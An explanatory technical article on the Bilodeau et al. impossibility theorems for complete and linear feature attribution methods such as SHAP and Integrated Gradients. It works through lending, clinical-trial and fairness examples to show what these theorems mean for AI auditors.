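# What impossibility theorems for feature attribution imply for auditing AI systems

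## What feature attribution is and what auditors ask of it

Feature attribution methods give each input of a machine learning model a number for its contribution to one prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution method might assign −0.12 to income, −0.20 to existing debt, and +0.03 to years at current address. The best-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, as neural networks and other accurate but opaque models replaced simple ones that a person could inspect. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) cited this tension between accuracy and interpretability as their reason for proposing SHAP, now one of the most widely used attribution methods.

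Auditors, who check AI systems for regulators, customers or developers, use the same numbers to infer what a model relies on and what would change its decision. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, cannot in general beat random guessing at such questions.

### Models, features and baselines

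For an auditor's purposes, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₚ), the features, and returns a number f(x), the prediction. In lending, the features might include income and debt, and the prediction might be an estimated probability of repayment, which the lender compares with a cut-off to make a decision. In an image classifier, each pixel can be a feature, and in a text classifier, each word can be. An attribution describes the trained f as it is, so if the model has learned something false about borrowers, a perfect attribution would describe that error.

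Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) to compare the case at hand with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies this by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. But a neural network has no setting for an absent pixel, so the person running the method has to choose a stand-in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, including all zeros, the population average, draws from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. Different choices can give different numbers for the same model and prediction.

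### Four explainers

An explainer is any particular attribution method. The simplest is the gradient, which gives feature i the slope of the output in that feature's direction at the input x:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to map which parts of a picture support a given class. This takes one backward pass through the network and needs no baseline, but the gradient describes the function only near x. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

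Integrated Gradients, which the same three researchers proposed as the remedy, collects slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the flat example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. On a real network, the calculation takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

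SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Write v(S) for the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and all the others take values drawn from the baseline. Then

SHAPᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials look worse than they are. Line the features up in some order, switch them one at a time from baseline value to actual value, and note how much the output moves when feature i switches. SHAP is the average of that movement over all possible orders, and the factorial term is just the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Because the number of sets doubles with every added feature, practical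 software estimates the sum by sampling.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input x, deleting some words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear model, restricted to a handful of features, to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. The linear model may fit poorly, even close to x, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how good the fit is along with the explanation.

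### Completeness and linearity

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share two properties, and the impossibility theorem applies to every method that has both. Bilodeau and colleagues define these properties as follows.

A method is complete if the attributions always sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. In symbols, φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E f(X), where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and X is drawn from the baseline. Completeness does not mean that the method has found or ranked every feature that matters. It is a reasonable condition when the output is an amount to be divided among the features, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data.

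Linearity applies to models with no interaction between features, those of the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). A method is linear if, for such a model, the attribution of each feature depends only on that feature's own function, value and baseline. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for a broader condition, that the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.)

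When features don't interact, completeness and linearity together fully determine each feature's attribution. Linearity reduces the problem to a model with one feature, where completeness requires φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E fᵢ(Xᵢ). This is the difference between the function's value at xᵢ and its average over the baseline, and it gives no information about the slope at xᵢ.

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the formula becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − E Xᵢ), which Lundberg and Lee derive for SHAP. Even in this simple case, an attribution can have a different sign from the weight. If a model rewards higher credit scores, an applicant with a below-average score gets a negative attribution for it, and an applicant with exactly the average score gets zero, whatever the weight.

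The gradient and LIME fall outside the class because their attributions need not sum to any particular value. Integrated Gradients belongs to it if the function is smooth enough. Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a later proof that this condition is too weak, and they require a stronger one, such as that f be continuously differentiable. For example, min(x₁, x₂) is differentiable almost everywhere, but the straight path from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along its crease, where the partial derivatives in the formula do not exist.

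### One function, three formulas

A lender might score an applicant 1 if they have a guarantor (a = 1) or collateral (b = 1), and 0 if they have neither. The function f(a,b) = a + b − ab gives this score, because it is a logical "or" when a and b are 0 or 1. In this example, the input is (1,1), an applicant with both, and the baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither.

For the gradient, ∂f/∂a = 1 − b and ∂f/∂b = 1 − a. At (1,1) both are 0, so the attribution is (0,0).

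Integrated Gradients follows the path of points (α, α) from baseline to input, as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope in a at each point is 1 − α, which integrates to 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 1, gives feature a's attribution, 1/2. The function is symmetric in a and b, so b also gets 1/2.

SHAP averages a's effect over the two orders in which a and b can switch. If a switches first, the output changes by f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1 − 0 = 1. If a switches second, it changes by f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The average is 1/2, and again the same holds for b.

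Both complete methods give (1/2, 1/2), which sums to f(1,1) − f(0,0) = 1, as completeness requires. Removing only the guarantor leaves the score at f(0,1) = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and removing only the collateral leaves it at f(1,0) = 1. With collateral in place, the guarantor never affects the score, because f(a,1) = a + 1 − a = 1 for every a. The gradient of (0,0) correctly reflects this, but an auditor who took it to mean that the model ignores both features would also be wrong, because removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

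One might reply that 1/2 is a sensible share of the credit when either feature would have been enough. It is, but other functions give the same shares. Here are two more, with the same input and the same baseline:

| Function | Gradient at (1,1) | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Output after setting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab (either is enough) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
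| (a + b)/2 (each counts half) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| ab (both are necessary) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |

Depending on the model, losing the guarantor would leave this applicant's score unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero, yet the complete attributions are identical in all three rows. The gradient differs between the models only because each function is a straight line in a when b is fixed. It would fail on a curve that flattens out, like the ReLU example.

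Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3) with baseline (0,0). Along the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to it and returns (1,0). SHAP returns (1/2, 1/2). They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". For an audit, Integrated Gradients' zero for x₂ is more worrying, because setting x₂ to its baseline value of 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

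### Audits, auditors and access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a stricter definition for the most capable general-purpose systems, in which third parties with access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against standards.

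Three groups do what is called AI auditing. Developers' own staff know the system best but have a stake in the result. Outside firms and research groups have less of a stake, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they often lack the access they need to assess risk. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and chose what to disclose.

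What an auditor can do with an explainer depends on access, and for this purpose three levels matter.

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the predictions. This is enough to compute LIME, and SHAP in the form given above, because both only require running the model, though the auditor has to supply the baseline. The gradient and Integrated Gradients require slopes, which this auditor can only approximate by changing each input slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are sure to match how the system behaves in use. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought to try.

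At the next level, the auditor gets outputs with explanations supplied by the developer, who has chosen the explainer and the baseline and run the calculation. This only loosely resembles what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, which lets an auditor see some of the model's internal quantities, such as activations, rather than just the result of the developer's calculation.

An auditor with full, or white-box, access can inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients, and can retrain the model. They can run all four explainers and experiment on the model's internals. Casper and colleagues treat documents, training data and the developer's internal test results as a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box", which can accompany any of the three levels.

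### The questions auditors ask

Auditors mostly use feature attributions to find out whether a model uses a given feature, whether that feature raises or lowers the output, and what would have changed the decision.

The first question comes up with spurious features, which a model ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The second and third come up in recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to do differently. Bilodeau and colleagues define the first two precisely for a model f near a given input x. They hold all features but one fixed and let that one vary within a set distance δ of its actual value. The model is insensitive to the feature if the output does not change. The feature pushes the output upward if the output is higher on average above the actual value than below it. The third question, in the same terms, is whether some value in the range moves the output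 across the cut-off. All three concern counterfactual model behaviour, meaning what f would return for inputs other than x.

A list of attributions does not obviously contain that information. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) suggests thinking of an attribution as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. It compresses something large into a few numbers, and someone has to establish separately whether those numbers answer a given question. According to the paper, some explanations do answer a clear question. For example, the nearest input that gets a different decision shows, by construction, what would need to change. Attributions are meant to show which features are "important", but the paper considers the link between that word and the formulas too unclear to rely on.

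Attributions can still be useful in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attribution pointed the researchers to the problem, and the word count, which anyone could repeat, explained why the classifier had learned to use the word.

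A study of cancer trials relied more heavily on the attribution values themselves. Drug trials admit only patients who meet certain eligibility criteria, and strict criteria exclude many people who want to enrol. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (*Nature*, 2021) built a tool called Trial Pathfinder to find out which criteria could be dropped. As *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* recounts, it used electronic health records to re-create completed lung cancer trials under different entry rules. Its output was the hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rate of treated patients with that of the comparison group, so a lower ratio favours the drug. Each criterion then received a Shapley value, which *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes as the average contribution that adding the criterion makes to the hazard ratio,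 over all combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues concluded, in a passage that Bilodeau and colleagues quote, that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

The inference does not hold in general, because an average can be near zero when its parts are not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.85 with criterion A alone, 0.80 with B alone and 0.75 with both. Adding A first raises the ratio by 0.05, adding it second lowers it by 0.05, and its Shapley value is exactly zero. Yet dropping A from the full list moves the ratio from 0.75 to 0.80. (The theorem itself is not needed for this, and strictly speaking does not cover it, since Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for features that vary continuously and a criterion is either on or off.)

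None of this shows that the trial study reached the wrong conclusion. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* also reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. That result is about the relaxed criteria themselves and does not depend on how anyone interprets a Shapley value. The study's conclusions matter in practice, though, because James Zou, who led the work, told Siranosian (2022), in *A conversation with James Zou*, that the findings may help relax restrictive criteria in actual trials.

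### Changing the input and changing the world

The question "What if this feature were different?" can mean two things. A model-level change alters one input value and holds the others fixed, as in all the calculations above. A world-level change alters the real-world fact behind the value, and other inputs may change with it. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job in another city raises their income but also resets their years at current address to zero. A model-level test that changes only income could therefore show the model approving a loan that it would refuse once both inputs changed.

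Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using a conditional expectation for v(S), with the missing features drawn from cases that match x on the features in S. For convenience, they approximated it by treating features as independent, which gives the marginal version defined earlier. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the most common software computes this marginal version. The conditional and marginal versions can differ a great deal when features are correlated.

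In a hypothetical town with two equally large districts, everyone in district 0 belongs to ethnic group 0 and everyone in district 1 belongs to ethnic group 1. A model scores people by district alone, so f(district, group) = district. For a resident of district 1, with the whole town as baseline, the marginal version attributes 1/2 to district and 0 to group. In the conditional version, either feature is enough to determine the score, so v is 1/2 when neither is known and 1 otherwise, and each feature gets 1/4.

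Which version is right depends on what the auditor wants to find out. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal version, because dropping a feature should be an intervention on the model's input and not an observation about the population. The model never reads the group variable, so a method that credits it with 1/4 is wrong about the model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) covers both sides of the debate. An auditor looking for redlining, which is denying services by neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, may want the group variable to receive credit because the district reveals it.

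The conditional version still does not describe a change in the world. It follows correlations in both directions, so changing a person's address can also change their likely ethnicity in the calculation, even though moving house does not change anyone's ethnicity. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a version that is meant to describe changes in the world. It sets features to chosen values and passes the effects on to other features along causal links. The auditor therefore has to know or assume which features cause which, and access to the model does not provide that information.

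The audit claim "the decision does not depend on ethnicity" can therefore be true of a lender in one sense and false in another. In the invented town, it is true of the model because changing the group entry never changes the score. But the residents' scores still differ by group, since everyone in group 1 scores 1 and everyone in group 0 scores 0.

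## Why complete and linear attributions cannot settle counterfactual questions

SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same attributions to all three guarantor-and-collateral models above, although losing the guarantor had a different effect in each. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) prove that every complete and linear method has this problem if the class of possible models is even moderately rich. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class behaves that way and receives that attribution, so an auditor who has only the attribution cannot infer the behaviour.

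### The auditor's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's question as a choice between two hypotheses about a model f near an input x. For a spurious feature, the null hypothesis is that f is insensitive to feature j within distance δ of x, and the alternative is that the output varies substantially. For recourse, the null hypothesis might be that the feature lowers the output, and the alternative that it raises it. F₀ is the set of models that satisfy the null hypothesis, and F₁ is the set that satisfy the alternative.

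The auditor chooses between the two hypotheses with a test h, which takes only the list of attributions Φ(f) and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, the everyday rule "if income has a positive attribution, more income raises the score" is a test that returns 1 if income's attribution is positive and 0 otherwise. A test can also use any threshold, combine several features' attributions in any way, and include any amount of randomness.

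Two rates describe how good a test is:

Specificity(h) = the minimum, over all f in F₀, of 1 − h(Φ(f))

Sensitivity(h) = the minimum, over all f in F₁, of h(Φ(f))

(If no model attains the minimum, the greatest lower bound replaces it.) Specificity is the guaranteed probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting a false one. These rates describe the worst model in each class, whereas in medicine they are usually averages over patients. This standard is demanding, but it suits an auditor who doesn't know what training produced and may be dealing with a developer who wants to hide something.

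The benchmark is an auditor who ignores the model and rejects with probability q, which Bilodeau and colleagues call random guessing. This auditor has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so the two always sum to 1. An auditor who never rejects is the case q = 0, with perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. A test beats random guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1.

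### Two assumptions and the theorem

The baseline has to include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If Xⱼ is feature j's value in a random draw from the baseline, this means that P(|Xⱼ − xⱼ| > δ) > 0. This condition nearly always holds in practice. For example, if the baseline is the training data and δ is a pay rise that an applicant could plausibly get, many people in the data will have incomes that differ from the applicant's by more than δ.

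The other assumption is that the class of models is rich enough for a model to do one thing near x and something else further off. Let g be a function that has the behaviour in question on the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ and continues in straight lines outside it. For the argument below, it is enough that the class contains

f(z) = g(zⱼ) + c × max(0, |zⱼ − xⱼ| − δ)

for every such g and every number c. The second term is zero throughout the neighbourhood and rises or falls in a straight line on either side of it. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the requirement as a class that can represent piecewise linear functions, and they note that ordinary neural networks with ReLU units meet it.

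Under these assumptions, their Theorem 3.3 covers every complete and linear attribution method and every test h that uses only its output:

Specificity(h) ≤ 1 − Sensitivity(h)

The right-hand side is what random guessing achieves at the same sensitivity. For instance, if a test guarantees a 90% chance of catching a model that relies on a watermark, its guaranteed chance of clearing a model that ignores the watermark is at most 10%. An auditor could get the same two rates by flagging each model at random with 90% probability.

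### Any behaviour can have any attribution

Most of the work is in Theorem 3.4, which pairs arbitrary local behaviour with arbitrary attributions. The argument starts from the formula in the previous section for models without interactions:

Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E fⱼ(Xⱼ)

If the function changes only outside the neighbourhood, the first term stays the same but the baseline average in the second term changes.

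It moves by a predictable amount. Let κ be the baseline average of max(0, |Xⱼ − xⱼ| − δ), which is positive because the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood. The model f above then has the attribution

Φⱼ = g(xⱼ) − E g(Xⱼ) − cκ

Feature j has the target attribution t when c = (g(xⱼ) − E g(Xⱼ) − t)/κ. Since κ is not zero, such a c exists for every target and every local behaviour g.

For a numerical example, suppose that a lender's model uses only income. On its scale, the applicant's income is 0, incomes in the baseline are uniform between −1 and 1, and the applicant could change their income by up to 0.2. The model is

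f(z) = z + c × max(0, |z| − 0.2)

Within 0.2 of the applicant, f(z) = z whatever c is, so a higher income means a higher score. The score at 0 is 0. Over the baseline, z averages 0, and max(0, |z| − 0.2) averages

∫ from 0.2 to 1 of (z − 0.2) dz = 0.8²/2 = 0.32

The attribution is therefore 0 − 0.32c = −0.32c. Setting c = −3.125 gives +1, and setting c = 3.125 gives −1.

Replacing the first z in the formula with −z leaves its average at 0, so the attributions stay the same, but a higher income now lowers the score near the applicant. Removing the first term makes the model flat there, also without changing the attributions.

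| Score near the applicant | c | Attribution | Score at income −1 | Score at income 0.1 | Score at income 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with income | −3.125 | +1 | −3.5 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Rises with income | 3.125 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Falls with income | −3.125 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Falls with income | 3.125 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Flat | −3.125 | +1 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Flat | 3.125 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

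The attribution of +1 means that the applicant scores one point above the baseline's average score, which is true in all three models with that attribution. But 80% of the people in the baseline have incomes that this applicant cannot reach, and their scores determine most of that average.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same attribution in every row. The corners at ±0.2 do not affect Integrated Gradients, because a path along a single feature crosses each corner at one point. A fixed baseline doesn't help either. With the baseline at −1, the rising model has the attribution f(0) − f(−1) = 1 − 0.8c, which is −1 when c = 2.5.

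### From the construction to the bound

Theorem 3.3 follows from Theorem 3.4, which implies that for any attribution value a, some model in F₀ and some model in F₁ both have that attribution. The test receives the same input for both models, so it returns the same probability h(a). Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(a) and its sensitivity is at most h(a), so their sum is at most 1.

The argument also shows which tests reach the bound. Every attribution value occurs in both classes, so specificity equals 1 minus the largest value that h takes, and sensitivity equals the smallest. The sum is therefore

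Specificity(h) + Sensitivity(h) = 1 − (largest value of h − smallest value of h)

The sum of specificity and sensitivity equals 1 only if h returns the same probability for every attribution, so the test amounts to flipping a coin. Any test that uses the attribution has a worse guarantee than one that ignores it. The common sign rule wrongly classifies the third model in the table as rising and the second as falling, so its specificity and sensitivity are both 0, the lowest possible values.

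The full list of attributions is no more useful than a single entry, because in a model with many features, one can add a separate one-feature function for each feature and set each attribution independently. Knowing the prediction does not help either, because all six models give this applicant a score of 0.

The impossibility result holds even for simple models. Those in the table have three linear pieces each, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes neural networks that assign credit to groups of features, describes the theorem as unsurprising roughly because a linear summary obviously cannot capture a model made of a large number of linear pieces. A network with one hidden layer of four ReLU units computes any model in the table exactly, since ReLU(z − 0.2) + ReLU(−z − 0.2) gives the second term of the formula and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) gives z.

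Complexity also doesn't distinguish the models a test gets right from those it gets wrong. The rising and falling models with the same c are mirror images, so they are equally complex by any reasonable measure. Bilodeau and colleagues point out more generally that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model that it gets wrong.

### What this means for recourse and spurious features

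Bilodeau and colleagues derive a separate corollary for each of the two tasks. For recourse, they show that no test based on a complete and linear method can do better than guessing whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output near x. If the lender approves scores of 0.1 or more, the applicant in the example falls short under all six models. Raising their income to 0.1 gets them the loan under the two rising models but takes them further from approval under the two falling ones. Under the two flat models, no change within reach makes a difference. An adviser who told the applicant to earn more because income had an attribution of −1, or not to bother because it had +1, would have no basis for the advice.

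For spurious features, the corollary rules out inferring from a large attribution that the model is sensitive to small changes in a feature, or from a zero attribution that it is not. The flat model with c = −3.125 gives income an attribution of +1, even though small changes in income do nothing. At the same input, f(z) = 100z gives income an attribution of 0 because the applicant has exactly the average income, but changing income by 0.1 moves the score by 10 points. An auditor who looked for spurious features by listing the large attributions would flag the first model and miss the second.

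A radiologist would make the first mistake by seeing a large attribution on a watermark and concluding that making the watermark slightly fainter would change the diagnosis. The attribution may instead reflect how the model treats images with no watermark. A hospital may be worried about exactly that, but it is a different question, and the auditor has to choose δ to fit the question. If δ is large enough to cover removing the watermark completely, the theorem still applies as long as some of the baseline lies further away than δ.

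### The gradient does better, but only close to the input

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed where complete and linear methods fail. If a model's slope in some feature is positive at x and varies continuously, it stays positive in some small neighbourhood of x, so the sign of the gradient gives the right direction there. In the table, the gradient at 0 is 1 for the rising models, −1 for the falling ones and 0 for the flat ones. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not similarly help SHAP or Integrated Gradients. After reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.02, the construction still produces attributions of +1 and −1, and the required magnitude of c is only about 2.08.

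But the proof chooses the neighbourhood size δ separately for each model, and no single δ works for every model in a rich class. For example, f(z) = z − 100z³ has a slope of 1 at 0, but its average value is −0.1 between 0 and 0.2 and +0.1 between −0.2 and 0. On the definition that Bilodeau and colleagues use, this feature counts as lowering the output at δ = 0.2, although the gradient is positive. An auditor usually has to fix δ in advance, based on what applicants can actually change, and then the gradient comes with no guarantee either. A gradient of exactly zero is even less useful, because z², −z² and a constant all have zero gradient at 0.

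Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, identify the missing condition by a different route. They start with all the functions in some class that match the observed prediction, rather than with a question for the explanation to answer. They then measure how well those functions can fit random labels, a standard measure called Rademacher complexity. An explanation is informative if discarding the functions that don't match it lowers this complexity. Gradients are never informative for the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. Changing almost any such function in a tiny region around x can give it whatever slope the explanation reports there, without changing its values at the other sampled points.

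Gradients become informative when the slope is bounded and cannot change faster than some rate β. The limit on the rate also restores the guarantee about direction, because a slope of size s then keeps its sign for a distance of at least s/β. But the gradient at one point does not reveal β, so someone has to establish it by other means.

The same paper considers functions that stay within ε of a straight line but may wiggle steeply along it. For these functions, the gradient mostly reflects the wiggle and is again uninformative. The wiggle barely affects SHAP, because every average in its formula shifts by at most ε and each attribution therefore shifts by at most 2ε. However, a change to the function far from the input can shift a SHAP value by any amount while leaving the gradient unchanged. An auditor's choice between the two methods therefore determines which kind of irregularity can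 distort the results.

Günther and colleagues also extend the negative result for SHAP to decision trees, which the construction with straight-line pieces does not cover because trees are piecewise constant. For trees of unlimited depth, SHAP is uninformative because it depends only on the tree's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x, and a deep enough tree can fit any finite sample without changing its outputs at those points. The result also holds for sums of one-feature trees, even though these have no interactions and are usually SHAP's best case. With a fixed limit on depth, SHAP becomes informative for large enough samples, but "informative" only means that the attribution rules out enough functions to lower the complexity measure. The attribution's sign still may not give the direction of the feature's effect.

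### How often the sign is wrong

The results so far concern worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, where the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline has mean zero, but they don't list this assumption.

A figure of 50% can arise when a = 0. The model is then f(x) = −x, which decreases everywhere. With a mean of zero, the attribution at x is −x, which is positive for every x below zero. If inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, half of them have a positive attribution, which wrongly suggests that the function is increasing.

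*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a study of how people change their features in response to explanations, gives an example in which changing only the baseline data flips the sign of a Shapley value. The model is x₁ − x₂², and the person's features are (16, 4). The slope in x₂ is −8, so raising x₂ lowers the score. If x₂ is uniform between 2 and 5 in the baseline, x₂² averages 13, and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28, and the Shapley value is −16 + 28 = +12. Someone who took the sign as advice would lower x₂ in the first case and raise it in the second, even though the model is the same.

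A result by Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, helps to explain the switch. They study methods that satisfy completeness, a stronger form of linearity, and a requirement that a feature with no effect anywhere gets zero. For smooth models, they show that such attributions equal the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cannot change the attribution too abruptly, the model's curvature limits the size of this remainder, and for a linear model it disappears. For one feature without interactions, a Taylor expansion gives a simple version:

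Φ = f′(x) × (x − E X) + remainder, where |remainder| ≤ (M/2) × E(X − x)²

Here M is the largest size of the second derivative, which is 2 in the example. With the first baseline, the mean is 3.5, and the Shapley value is the sum of −8 × 0.5 = −4 from the slope and +1 from the curvature. With the second baseline, the mean is 5, which puts the person below average. The slope then contributes −8 × (−1) = +8, and the curvature contributes +4.

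An auditor could also use the formula to bound the slope from the attribution. With the attribution of +12, the second baseline and a proven limit of M = 2, the auditor could calculate that the slope lies between −16 and −8, so it must be negative. This is impossible in the lending example because the slope jumps at ±0.2, so there is no limit M. The applicant's income also equals the baseline mean, so the slope term is zero and the attribution consists entirely of the remainder.

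### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility result does not apply to a class that contains only linear models. Such a class is not rich enough for the construction, because a linear model's behavior near x determines its behavior everywhere. An auditor who knows that the model is linear and knows the baseline mean can recover a feature's weight exactly by dividing its attribution by the feature's distance from that mean, unless the person's value for the feature equals the mean. In practice, the difficulty is knowing that the model is linear, which the attributions do not show.

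The theorem also does not rule out using a nonzero SHAP value to learn about the model as a whole. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists a property it calls uninformativeness, which means that in the marginal version of SHAP, a feature that never changes the output gets a value of exactly zero. So a correctly computed nonzero value shows that the feature changes the output for at least some inputs. Those inputs may be far from the case being explained, and a value of zero does not show whether the feature ever changes the output.

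SHAP can give the correct effect of a particular change if the auditor chooses the baseline to match it. Suppose the baseline is a single input that differs from x only in feature j. SHAP then gives that feature f(x) minus the output at the baseline, which is exactly the effect of the change. This is consistent with the impossibility result because, when δ equals the size of the change, the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood and the first assumption fails. But the auditor has then only run the model on two inputs and subtracted the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing and calculate how many runs it takes.

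The theorem does not cover the gradient, LIME, or the conditional version of SHAP when features are correlated. In the two-district town, conditional SHAP credited an ethnic group variable that the model never used, so the attribution could not have depended only on the feature's own function. Bilodeau and colleagues leave this version to future work. When features are independent, the conditional and marginal versions coincide, and the theorem applies.

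In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank the internal components of a language model by training the ranking on whatever loss function the user chooses. They argue that the theorem does not apply because only the order of their scores matters, and adding a constant to every score leaves that order unchanged. They also present the method as what Bilodeau and colleagues had asked for, "a method that directly optimizes the task". The second point is more important, because a method outside the theorem's scope can still fail, so the ranking still has to be tested on the task.

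The theorem establishes that each test fails for some models in the class, but the audited model may not be one of them, so it does not follow that every attribution misleads. Whether training tends to produce such models is a separate, empirical question, which Bilodeau and colleagues also examine. An auditor cannot tell from the attributions alone whether the audited model is one of them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a rejected borrower, who cannot know whether the bank's decision function is well behaved or erratic. The paper proposes requiring the provider of an explanation to state which conclusions the explanation supports.

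### Two misreadings

A method can be both complete and linear, as SHAP is. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes both properties and limits what a method that has them can reveal about a model. Some later papers misstate this. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". They add to the confusion by using "complete" in their own theorem for a method that ranks every feature, rather than one whose attributions add up to a total.

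The misreading resembles a true statement by Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who point out that completeness leads to a contradiction if it does not refer to a particular baseline. The attributions would then have to sum to f(x) − f(x′) for every x′ at once. Since a fixed list of numbers has only one sum, f would have to be constant. This problem does not arise for Bilodeau and colleagues because they define completeness relative to a chosen baseline.

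Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata", and they infer that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. The theorem does not support this inference, because it compares a method's output with the model's behaviour, not with another method's output. The proof needs only models without interactions, and on those models any two complete and linear methods with the same baseline must agree exactly. In the lending model where a higher income lowers the applicant's score, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give income an attribution of +1. An auditor who ran the second method to check the first would find perfect agreement, but could not tell from the attribution whether a higher income raises or lowers the score.

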